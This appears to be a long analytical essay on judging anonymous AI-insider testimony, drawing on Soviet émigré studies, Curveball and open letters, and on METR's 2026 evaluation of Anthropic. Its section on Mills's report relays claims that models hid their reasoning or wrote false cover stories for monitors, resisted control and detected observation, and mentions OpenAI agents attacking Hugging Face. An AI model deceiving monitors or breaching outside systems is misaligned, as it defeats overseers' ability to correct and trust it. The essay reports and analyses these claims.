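Most of the emigrants were Jewish, so one member of the team, Donna Bahry, compared them by how strongly they identified as Jewish. The groups gave different answers about ethnic discrimination in education and jobs, but did not differ significantly on whether farming or medical care should be private. All the groups favoured private farming and public medical care. Approval of Soviet-style medicine would also be surprising from people trying to condemn the Soviet system to an American interviewer.

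Two further checks tested the emigrants' memory. The project interviewed some married couples separately, and husbands and wives largely agreed about their income, spending and living space. The emigrants' averages were also close to official Soviet figures. They reported 13.5 square metres of housing per person, compared with an official 12.9, and a working week of 40.0 hours, compared with 40.6. These matches suggest that people remembered well and had lived much as other city dwellers did. They are weaker evidence of candour about politics, because people had little reason to lie about living space.

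### What émigrés can and cannot show

Millar thought the Harvard findings had held up after the Soviet Union released much new data and admitted foreign visitors in the 1950s. He was promoting a successor project, so he had a reason to think well of the first. The Spectator's *State of the Union*, a review of the Harvard researchers' book *The Soviet Citizen*, complained that they had attempted something their method could not do. Joseph Berliner, an economist who had worked on the Harvard Project, reported that most scholars came to accept its findings as a basis for conclusions about Soviet society.

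Berliner also cautioned that the share of refugees who accept the regime's values does not show what share of Soviet citizens do. Émigrés are more reliable on how an institution works, or which groups are more discontented, than on how many people hold an opinion. Even comparisons between groups can change with time. In the Harvard Project, young and educated refugees were the most favourable to the system, but in the later survey, young and educated émigrés were among the most critical. Soviet society may have changed between the two surveys, and the kind of people who managed to leave had changed as well.

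A skewed sample can still set a limit on the true figure when the direction of its bias is known. Fewer than 30% of the later emigrants had ever read samizdat, the illegal literature that circulated in typescript. Millar inferred that an even smaller share of the general population had read it.

In *Witness to Transformation* (2011), Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland studied who leaves North Korea, using surveys of more than 1,300 refugees in China and 300 in South Korea. The refugees came disproportionately from the north-east, which borders China and suffered badly in the famine of the 1990s, and most had left mainly for economic reasons. Treating them as typical would therefore make the rest of the country seem as poor as the north-east.

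Researchers can partly correct for an unrepresentative group of refugees by reweighting their answers. In an invented example, 70% of refugees come from the north-east, where only 15% of the population lives. If 60% of north-eastern refugees and 30% of the others report going hungry, the figure for all refugees is 51%. Weighting each region by its share of the population lowers this to about 35%. The method works for anything a census records, such as region, age or sex, but it cannot correct the figure if the hungriest people within each region were the ones who left.

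Governments also influence who is available to interview. Millar points out that Soviet authorities refused to let anyone emigrate whom they did not want Western intelligence services to question. The 2,793 emigrants could describe shops, schools and factories, but the people who knew most about weapons and the leadership were largely still in the Soviet Union.

Protecting witnesses can make their accounts harder to check. The Harvard Project promised its refugees anonymity, identified them by case number and did not record their voices. Interviewers took notes and dictated the contents in English for typists. According to Brandenberger, most of the stories are now virtually impossible to verify independently. Readers of press reports about AI companies have the same difficulty when the sources are anonymous, though a journalist who knows the sources' names can at least confirm where they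 worked.

### Visitors with a guide

A visitor to a closed state observes it firsthand, but his hosts choose what he sees. Dallin, in *Bias and Blunders in American Studies on the USSR*, recalls the Americans who claimed to have "seen the future" in Lenin's Russia and found that it worked.

Henry Wallace, the US vice-president, visited Kolyma in May 1944, a region of gold mines and prison camps that the Soviet secret police ran in north-eastern Siberia. His hosts took him to a mine, a farm and a theatre, and he came away impressed. In *Soviet Asia Mission* (1946) he described the miners as strong young men who had come east from European Russia.

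Elinor Lipper, a prisoner in Kolyma at the time, later described the preparations for Wallace's visit in *Eleven Years in Soviet Prison Camps* (1951). The authorities took down the watchtowers along his route, kept prisoners out of sight and filled the shop windows with goods. At the farm he visited, office workers replaced the prisoners who normally looked after the pigs. They could not answer a question Wallace asked about the animals, and the interpreter had to step in. In 1952 Wallace publicly admitted that he had been wrong about the Soviet Union and had not understood what he was seeing in Kolyma.

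Wallace had no need to lie, and he really did see much of what he reported. But he would have seen full shops and healthy miners whether or not there were camps behind the hills, so his report was almost no evidence about whether the camps existed. Lipper had good reason to hate her jailers, but she had lived there before the guests arrived and could compare what they were shown with what was there before.

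The question about the pigs was the most informative moment of the tour because the hosts had not prepared for it. Visitors learn more if they choose the farm on the morning of the visit, bring their own interpreter or return unannounced. Similar precautions help at an AI company's demonstration. If staff choose the tasks, an impressive result is evidence that the model can do those tasks, but it is almost no evidence of how often the model fails at others. Guests who bring their own tasks have a better chance of learning that.

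### Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball" reached Germany in 1999 and sought asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped Iraq build biological weapons factories hidden in trucks. The Germans passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002 the American intelligence services told Congress that Iraq had such factories, and in February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim at the United Nations.

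Curveball had made up his story about the mobile factories. A presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction reported in March 2005 that nearly everything the United States thought it knew about them had come from him. Its report shows how his access, his incentives and his story were not properly checked.

He had worked as an engineer at an Iraqi facility, which gave him some real access, and analysts found his technical detail convincing. But his employer had dismissed him in 1995, at about the time he claimed to have begun work on the trucks. American investigators established this only after the invasion, partly by talking to people in Iraq who had known him.

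His incentives were easier to see. An asylum seeker with valuable secrets can expect better treatment than one without, and each new detail kept his hosts interested. In 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had lied, saying he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein's government. A real weapons engineer might have had the same motives, so they did not prove that his story was false, but they meant he might have told it whether or not it was true.

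American intelligence officers never questioned Curveball about his claims before the war because the Germans would not give them access. One American who met him in May 2000 for a medical examination thought he had a hangover and doubted that he was reliable. The Defense Intelligence Agency regarded itself as a channel for another service's reports and did not try to establish whether he was truthful. In autumn 2002 a German official warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator, but the claim still appeared in Powell's speech.

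Satellite images also conflicted with Curveball's account, showing a wall where he said trucks drove in and out of a building. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis had put up the wall temporarily to deceive them. They could have used the same reasoning to dismiss almost any photograph that contradicted him.

Under the Admiralty code, Curveball was an F, a source with no track record and no independent check. Analysts who found his information plausible treated him as a much more reliable source. This was the reverse of the habit Samet observed, since the story raised the source's grade. But a trained engineer can invent a technically plausible truck. Detail is good evidence of access only if someone without access could not have supplied it.

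### Grading AI insiders

Nearly every AI insider would also get an F, because nobody keeps a systematic record of how often their past statements proved true. Evidence later supported Daniel Kokotajlo's claim about Bing, but one success is a short record. Laplace's rule of succession offers a rough estimate of what such a record is worth. Starting from complete ignorance, a source who has been right *k* times out of *n* has a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being right next time. That is 67% after one success out of one and 92% after ten out of ten. The record only covers claims of a similar kind, so a correct report about a search engine adds little support to a forecast of catastrophe.

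Until there are such records, access and incentive are a better basis for a grade. The table below compares three common kinds of insider.

| Insider | Access to test results | Access to company plans | Gains from reassuring people | Gains from alarming them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current researcher who tests models and owns shares | Direct, for their own tests | Mostly secondhand | Keeps job and share value | Little, and may be dismissed |
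| Executive | Usually through summaries | Direct | Protects a large shareholding and a reputation | Perhaps rules that suit the company |
| Former researcher without shares, now at a campaigning nonprofit | Direct, but out of date | Secondhand and out of date | Perhaps a way back into the industry | Attention, funding and respect |

The grades in this table apply to claims as well as to people. The current researcher deserves the highest grade for saying "the model failed my test", because they ran the test and have something to lose by saying so. If the same researcher says that the board plans to release the model anyway, they have the same incentive but poor access to the facts, so the claim needs a second source.

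An executive who says that tests found no serious danger gets a low grade on both counts, because the executive is repeating a summary and would like it to be true. The executive is the best witness of the three on the company's plans for computing power, but may be overconfident in front of investors.

A former researcher at an AI company may be an excellent source on a test that managers cut short while he was there. He has something to gain from the accusation, so a reader should want a date, the name of the model and ideally a document. His opinion of a model trained after he left deserves little more weight than that of any other well-informed outsider.

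### Leavers, stayers and shareholders

The émigré studies suggest a test that nobody has yet published for AI companies: to put the same questions to people who left and people who stayed, with and without shares. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Share who agree | Stayed, owns shares | Stayed, no shares | Left, owns shares | Left, no shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw a safety test cut short to meet a launch date" | 31% | 33% | 32% | 35% |
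| "The leadership is reckless" | 12% | 24% | 41% | 63% |

On these figures, neither resentment nor money explains the reports of shortened tests, because contented shareholders make them almost as often as anyone else. The opinion about the leadership depends heavily on who is asked, but it may still be right. People who saw more recklessness had more reason to leave, just as former prisoners had more reason to hate the Soviet regime. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing leavers and stayers from the same team over the same months.

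Comparing staff who own shares with staff who don't raises a similar problem, because those without shares are likely to be contractors or recent arrivals, who may have seen less. It would be better to ask the same people twice, for example before and after the restrictions on selling Anthropic's shares end. If those who sold became more critical and those who kept their shares did not, money would be a likely reason for the difference, although people may also sell because they have become more critical.

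Single cases allow a crude version of the comparison. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, and Evan Hubinger stayed but agreed with him. Neither a grievance against a former employer nor a wish to please a current one can explain Hubinger's view. But both men had chosen to work on a technology they already considered dangerous, so they may share a bias that the comparison cannot reveal.

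How people left also matters. The refugees Harvard interviewed were useful partly because most had not chosen to leave. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is someone who leaves for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct, such as a partner's job abroad. The three public critics OpenAI dismissed did not choose to leave either, but they are not a neutral sample of its staff.

Interviewers could also borrow the "last normal period". A person who has decided to resign may lose access to meetings or start to notice only what confirms the decision. Asking about the months before the decision would give a fairer picture of ordinary work. Coxon was at Anthropic so briefly that he may have little normal period to describe.

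Small samples limit these comparisons. If the Soviet Interview Project had divided its sample into four groups of about 700, a difference of more than about 5 percentage points between two groups would have been unlikely to arise by chance. With 100 AI employees in four groups of 25, the difference would have to exceed about 27 points. A survey of that size could confirm the gap in opinions about the leadership between current employees with shares and former employees without them, but it could not show that every group reported shortened tests at the same rate, because it would miss most moderate differences.

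### Where the comparison with closed states fails

Soviet citizens needed the state's permission to leave the country, but even an AI company's best-informed staff can resign. The company can still pay them to stay and bind them with confidentiality agreements. Most people lived in the Soviet Union because they were born there, whatever they thought of it. Because people who stay at an AI company have chosen to, they are probably more comfortable with its conduct than a random group of people with the same knowledge would be. Outsiders should correct for this bias as well as the bias of those who left.

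AI staff can also move to a competitor, and some have worked at two or three companies. Those who have can say from experience whether a practice is unusual, which few Soviet refugees could do. But a researcher who resigns may want another job in the industry, and so has a reason to soften any criticism. Soviet refugees in Munich in 1950 did not have this reason, because they seldom expected to return.

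AI company insiders can talk to journalists without risking prison. A witness from a closed state often had one chance to speak, to whoever would listen, but a reporter can go back to an AI researcher with new questions, put the company's denial to her and ask who else was in the room. The Americans could not do this with Curveball, the Iraqi defector. However, insiders can also read each other's accounts in the press, and then they are no longer fully independent witnesses.

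The largest difference between AI companies and closed states is that outsiders can test a company's products. Outsiders could not settle whether Iraq had mobile weapons factories until after an invasion. Independent researchers can test an employee's claim that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks if the company later releases the model. The test may be imperfect because the public version often has safeguards that the internal one lacks, and some models may never be released. Claims about hidden incidents or the company's private use of its models remain about as hard to check as a refugee's account of what happens inside a government ministry.

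Even so, enough claims about models can be checked each year for outsiders to replace some of the Fs with real grades. They would have to record what each insider predicted before the release, including the predictions that everyone forgets because they were wrong.

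## What many sources add when they share a workplace

Readers who cannot judge how reliable an AI insider is can at least look for others who agree. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills about unreleased models for her report of 24 November 2026, and more than 1,100 signed a public letter in July. These numbers are much weaker evidence if the people work together, read the same messages and worry about the same few incidents.

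### When a second witness helps

A second witness corroborates the first if their report makes the claim more probable than the first report alone did. The likelihood ratio for the second report must therefore take the first as given. This ratio is the probability that the second witness agrees if the first is right, divided by the probability that they agree if the first is wrong.

Suppose an engineer says that a model escaped from its test environment. A colleague who checks the logs herself would agree 90% of the time if he is right and 30% of the time if he is wrong, so her agreement is 3 times as likely if he is right. If she believes whatever he tells her, she agrees either way, so that ratio is 1 and her agreement adds no evidence. If she takes his word 60% of the time and checks the logs the rest of the time, the ratio is (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9)/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), or about 1.3.

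In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) gives two examples of agreement that seems to add no evidence. A guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. And if four people repeat a rumour uncritically, hearing it from all four gives someone no more reason to believe it than hearing it from one.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the principle behind these examples does not always hold. An engineer who runs no tests may still be good at judging which colleagues have sound data. If she is, her choice of whom to believe is some evidence.

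The philosopher Zach Barnett argues that the weight of people's agreement depends on whether one should have expected it before they considered the question. If twenty people were certain to agree, their opinions count as one. So if two researchers joined Anthropic because they feared AI, the second researcher's fear adds little to the first's. A researcher who used to dismiss the danger and now fears it adds more. The investor Roy Bahat said in September that "sober researchers" who prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified", according to The Irish Times. This is a secondhand account of how those researchers felt, but if Bahat was right, their alarm deserves more weight than that of people who have always worried.

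### Twenty-four witnesses

Suppose each of 24 sources is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 1.5²⁴, or about 17,000. That would raise the probability that the model is unsafe from 20% to 99.98%.

Colleagues can all be wrong for the same reason, such as a flawed test or an alarming memo. Statisticians often allow for this by replacing the number of sources, *n*, with a smaller effective number. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of *r*, then

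effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 24 sources are worth 24/12.5, or 1.92, independent sources. Their combined ratio is 1.5 to the power of 1.92, or about 2.2.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of sources | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 17,000 | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 19 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 35% |
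| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 28% |

If colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as fewer than two independent sources, however many of them a reporter interviews. But this limit depends on how correlated their errors are, not on how often they agree. Good witnesses also agree because they are all right, so frequent agreement between colleagues doesn't prove that they copy each other.

The formula is also an approximation. It works well for averages of measurements, such as readings from several thermometers, but can mislead when people answer yes or no. Suppose each source, judging alone, would call the model unsafe 60% of the time if it were unsafe and 40% of the time if it were safe. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that all 24 sources judged alone, and otherwise they are all repeating one person's memo. The correlation is again 0.5. But 24 people judging alone on such weak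 evidence would almost never be unanimous, so if all 24 agree, they are almost certainly repeating the memo. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, the same as a single source.

Nobody has measured the correlation among staff at any AI company. A reader who puts it at 0.1 and one who puts it at 0.5 will draw very different conclusions from the same two dozen sources.

### What Mills's sources saw and what they fear

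Mills's sources told him some things that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI could have observed. They said that the strongest models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Someone with the test logs could check these claims, but Mills doesn't say which models did this, when, or in how many cases.

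Other statements are fears about the future. One researcher told her that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources also disagreed. Some thought the companies could solve the control problem, while others wanted all training of new models to stop.

Mills's central claim is that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. This is a claim about colleagues' opinions, which a source could have observed only in the meetings and chats they took part in. Anthropic and OpenAI had about 16,000 staff between them in July, based on LinkedIn profiles. If only 1% of them held this view, that would still be about 160 people, so two dozen sources cannot show that most staff agree. Senator Brian Schatz nonetheless described the alarm as nearly universal, according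 to IBTimes UK.

Worried staff also have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and they may recommend like-minded friends. Mills does not say how many of the people she spoke to disagreed, or how many sources came from each company. She describes some of her sources on a debate about training new models as "inside and outside those companies", so not all of them were employees.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security. Mills quotes neither company denying that it has models it cannot yet release safely. This is modest evidence for her report, because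 a company with a simple rebuttal would probably have given it.

Public statements by OpenAI are better corroboration. In August Sam Altman told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios, the news site Mills works for. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily stopped training some systems, according to Inc. Russia. In both cases OpenAI had a commercial reason to give the opposite impression.

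Other news outlets soon repeated the story. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* and The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) rely on Axios for everything they report about the sources, so all three articles count as one report about them. Retelling can also lose information. The Ukrainian version changed Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade to a "nonzero chance".

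The New Voice of Ukraine adds a named source, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who said in September that models were getting better at detecting when people are watching them. This supports one of the claims in Mills's report, unless Selsam was also one of her anonymous sources, in which case a reader would be counting him twice.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July, and later 1,386.

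akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made that day, counted 867 people who gave their names and 267 who did not. The table below breaks the list down by employer. The shares of staff use slightly later counts, which Andrew Trask divided by the number of employees on LinkedIn. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces his figures.

| Employer | Signatories | Share who were anonymous | Share of staff who signed | Employer's position |
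|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 24% | 9.8% | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 18% | 3.3% | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 191 | 35% | 1.9% | Neutral statement |
| Meta | 62 | 18% | No estimate | Chief executive argued against it |

The share of staff who signed depends on who counts as eligible. Jasmine Wang estimated that the final 1,386 signatories were 8–10% of staff, which implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000, but Trask counted 26,259 people at just three of the employers. If the letter is meant to show what informed researchers think, both the staff count and the signatory count should exclude most sales and office staff, since recruiters and account executives also signed.

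Most of these people risked little by signing. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter on the day it came out. According to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, staff had been circulating the letter before its release. The earliest signatories may therefore have taken a risk, but the public list does not show who they were.

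Meta's staff had more to lose by signing. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an argument against centralised control of AI the same day, and that his chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, was among the signatories. A signature from Meta is therefore better evidence of conviction than one from Anthropic, at least if the person knew Zuckerberg's views when they signed.

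Some signatories evidently still saw a risk in giving their names. More than a third of Google's were anonymous, perhaps because their employer had not taken a side. But fear of the employer cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly a quarter of Anthropic's were anonymous too. They may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online.

An employer's endorsement of a letter makes each signature weaker evidence that the signer is worried. Suppose 12% of worried employees and 6% of the others sign when their company supports the letter. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the signer being worried. If the company opposes the letter, perhaps only 5% of worried employees and 0.5% of the others sign, and the ratio is 10. The ratio for not signing is about 0.94 in the first company and 0.95 in the second, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of an employee's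 views in either.

The wording also limits what a signature can show. thezvi praises the drafters for asking only for preparation and leaving out the full extent of the danger, so that people with different beliefs could sign. He also concludes that many employees are "terrified". Some clearly are, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote beside his signature that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". But Gao's colleague Dean Ball signed while saying he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary. Because both could accept the text, the signatures cannot show how many signatories share Gao's view. They are better evidence that the signatories want governments to have a plan.

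People may also have signed for reasons unrelated to danger. Huxiu notes that some critics saw the letter as an attempt by leading companies to change the rules in their favour. OpenAI and Anthropic already shared a position on federal rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Rules on the pace of development could hurt competitors trying to catch up, and so benefit staff who own shares in the leading companies. This motive explains the Meta signatures less well.

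John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter for another reason, to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes an earlier letter about military uses of AI, which staff at the two companies wrote partly to let colleagues know where others stood. People who sign for this purpose want their signatures to affect what others do next.

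### How a group chat comes to agree

Seeing what colleagues have concluded can lead people to disregard their own evidence. Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee described it in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper.

Suppose 24 researchers each run a private test of whether a model is dangerous, and each test gives the right answer two times out of three. They post their conclusions in a group chat one at a time. Each researcher weighs the earlier conclusions together with their own result and goes with their own result if the evidence is evenly balanced.

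If the first two write "dangerous", the third has two results pointing to danger and at most one pointing to safety, so they write "dangerous" whatever their own test found. Everyone after them does the same. The chat ends up with 24 identical verdicts, but only the first two reflect a test result. Each of those two results has a likelihood ratio of 2, so the whole chat has a ratio of 4. If 24 people had all found danger without seeing each other's messages, the ratio would be about 17 million.

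In this model, groups of 24 people settle on the wrong answer 20% of the time. If they voted before talking, the majority would be wrong only about 5% of the time.

A cascade differs from preference falsification because nobody in it is pretending. The third researcher really believes that the model is dangerous, so an anonymous survey would find the same agreement that appears in the chat. A reporter would learn more by asking each person what their own test showed. Because the agreement rests on so little evidence, one person can reverse it by posting a convincing log.

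Staff at AI companies share information with each other. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, people at several companies talked in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to The Irish Times. Some joked that they had lost count of the AI safety chats they belonged to. Sources at Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore be less independent of each other than sources at rival companies normally are.

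In real chats, unlike in the model, people can post evidence as well as verdicts. The person who ran a test can correct a false rumour about it within minutes. Talking can make everyone better informed, even as it makes their remaining errors more alike, so agreement that follows a real argument over the evidence deserves some extra weight. But many of these gatherings were meant to raise awareness of AI's risks, and people who doubted the risks had little reason to attend.

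### Three explanations of one report

Intelligence analysts have a method for judging evidence that could fit several explanations. Richards Heuer described it in articles for the CIA, which were later collected in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends gathering people with different views to list every plausible explanation, then making a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side.

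Analysts take one piece of evidence at a time and judge how well it fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them equally well is useless for choosing between them, however dramatic it is. Heuer compares it to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it. Analysts finish by checking whether their conclusion depends on one or two pieces of evidence, and by naming future events that would change it.

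For Mills's report, three explanations are worth comparing:

- **Widespread observation:** staff on many teams have seen unreleased models escape their control.
- **Shared alarm:** a few frightening results have spread through common chats, and most sources are repeating them.
- **Useful hype:** the models are no harder to control than earlier ones, but talk of danger makes the companies look powerful.

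| Evidence | Widespread observation | Shared alarm | Useful hype |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two dozen sources describe the concern | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic keeps its "Model 2" internal | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Sources fear that executives will put profits first | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring it into line with its safety standards | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
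| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Mills gives few separate incidents from inside the companies | Fits less well | Fits | Fits |

Neither the number of sources, which is the report's most striking feature, nor the existence of strong unreleased models helps to choose between the explanations. A company can keep a model internal for ordinary reasons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Model 2, which its staff used heavily in August, was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release.

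The hype explanation has the most evidence against it. People who wanted to advertise the companies would be unlikely to accuse their executives of neglecting safety. Supporters of this explanation can cite The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, which describes both companies issuing warnings while releasing bigger models and preparing to sell shares. Heuer warns in *Improving Intelligence Analysis* that an analyst's assumptions about what is in another country's interest can determine the conclusion. Similarly, someone who assumes that any talk of danger raises a company's value could mark every row in the last column as a fit.

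The other two explanations are almost equally likely. The lack of separate incidents slightly favours shared alarm, but Mills may have left out details to protect her sources. To choose between the explanations, a reader would need to know whether the sources had in mind different incidents on different teams, which would support widespread observation, or the same incident, which would support shared alarm. Shared alarm would still be worrying, because a single true result can be enough to show that a model is unsafe to release.

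Such a table is useful here mainly for showing which missing facts matter, and filling it in does not guarantee a better judgement. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use Heuer's method or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced the tendency to favour one's first idea, and some signs that it made judgements less consistent.

### Evidence that does not depend on a witness

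Some evidence about AI companies does not depend on anyone inside them being honest or well informed. Satellite images show cooling equipment at data centres, and building permits and grid connections indicate how much electricity a site can use. A site that draws 100 megawatts can run about 67,000 chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they can complete about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, twice the training-compute threshold in California's SB 53.

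Data on a company's electricity can confirm that it was able to train a model as large as its staff describe, or cast doubt on the claim if it lacked the power. The data cannot show that the model hides its reasoning. They are also poor evidence about whether OpenAI stopped training some systems, because the company could have used the same chips to serve customers.

Later releases can confirm claims about what a model can do. In March 2026, senior AI developers and government officials told Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, that coming models were "scary good" at breaking into complex networks, NDTV reported. One of those models was Anthropic's unreleased Mythos. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would limit its preview of Mythos to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because it worried about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws (Axios' *Anthropic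 holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026)).

The announcement confirmed that insiders had described the company's view correctly. It was weaker evidence about the model itself, because VandeHei's sources and Anthropic may have relied on the same tests. The companies that received the preview could check the claim by trying the model on their own software. This check is least likely to be available for the models in Mills's report, because staff think nobody should release them.

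Insiders have also raised alarms often enough that an alarm alone is weak evidence of something new. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described experts resigning in protest and warning of grave dangers in February, before any of the models in the November report were public. A record of how often such warnings came before a release, and what outsiders then found, would show whether the warnings are related to the models being released or recur regardless of them.

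Records held by affected companies can confirm what a model did outside its developer's systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* reports that OpenAI's agents spent four days in July targeting Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Each company's logs can show when the agents got in, which credentials they used and what they reached. If both sets of logs match OpenAI's account, that supports it, because a mistake in Modal's records would not normally cause the same mistake in Hugging Face's. The logs cannot show what the agents were trying to achieve or what OpenAI's managers knew.

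Such a record can add more than doubling the number of witnesses. Suppose a log has a likelihood ratio of 10 and its errors are independent of those of the 24 sources in the earlier example. The sources alone raise the probability that the model is unsafe from 20% to 35%, and adding the log raises it to about 84%. Interviewing 24 more people from the same chats instead would raise the 35% by less than half a percentage point.

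## Outside evaluators as witnesses

The logs and test results that would settle most arguments about an AI company are on the company's computers. A company that does not want to publish them can let an outsider read them and report what they show. Someone who doesn't work for the company has then checked its claim, though the public still cannot.

How much readers should trust an outside evaluator's report depends on what the evaluator could see, whether its staff understood what they saw, who chooses and pays the evaluator, and what the company lets it publish.

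A weakness in one of these can cancel a strength in another. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and that an evaluator reassures the public about 95% of the safe ones. When the company blocks a finding, the evaluator's report looks like one that found no problems.

| Share of unsafe models in which the evaluator finds the fault | Share of those findings it can publish | Chance that a model is unsafe after a clean report |
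|---|---|---|
| 40% | All | 14% |
| 80% | All | 5% |
| 80% | Half | 14% |

If better access doubles the number of faults an evaluator finds, but the company blocks publication of half of them, the public learns of no more faults than before.

The right to announce that something is missing solves part of this problem, because readers can then tell which reports were censored. The announcement is weaker evidence of danger if the company also removes material for other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. If the company deletes material from reports on 40% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, a notice of deletions has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of danger. If deleting trade secrets raises the rate for safe models to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.

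### METR at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in his statement in ETV Bharat that the company had begun the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic did not have to take part. According to Head Topics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*, METR wrote that the company shared more than the two had first planned.

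thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what it received, which included:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount Anthropic had spent running AI agents on them
- past figures on computing power and on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models
- staff numbers, and records crediting particular people with particular advances
- counts of the code that the company and some research teams had written
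- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them
- internal documents about research that models had done on their own

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Two Anthropic researchers met often with its team, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring how much AI speeds up research.

METR could hardly have made sense of the data in 11 weeks without such help. But the arrangement resembled Henry Wallace's tour of Kolyma, because in both cases the people who explained the evidence worked for the host. METR was better protected than Wallace because it could compare what these people told it with code counts, surveys and interviews with their colleagues.

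METR was less well protected against inaccurate test scores. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's own scores, so an inflated score for an unreleased model would probably have inflated METR's estimate too.

### The estimate

Anthropic combines its models' results on many tests into an index called the AECI, its version of an index by Epoch AI. METR found that since October 2025 the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

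Since early summer, Anthropic had finished training three models that it had not released: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. Anthropic's published estimate, in the document accompanying its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. With its access, METR got a higher figure because it included newer unreleased models, Infobae explains. thezvi notes that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump when Anthropic built Mythos.

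Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. A speed-up of 1.1 would be barely noticeable. The 95% interval does not extend that low because it accounts only for random error within one method, not for uncertainty about which method is best.

The estimated speed-up depends heavily on the earlier rate. For example, an index that now rises by 19 points a year has sped up by a factor of 1.9 if it used to rise by 10, but by only 1.4 if a fairer figure for the earlier period is 13.6. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

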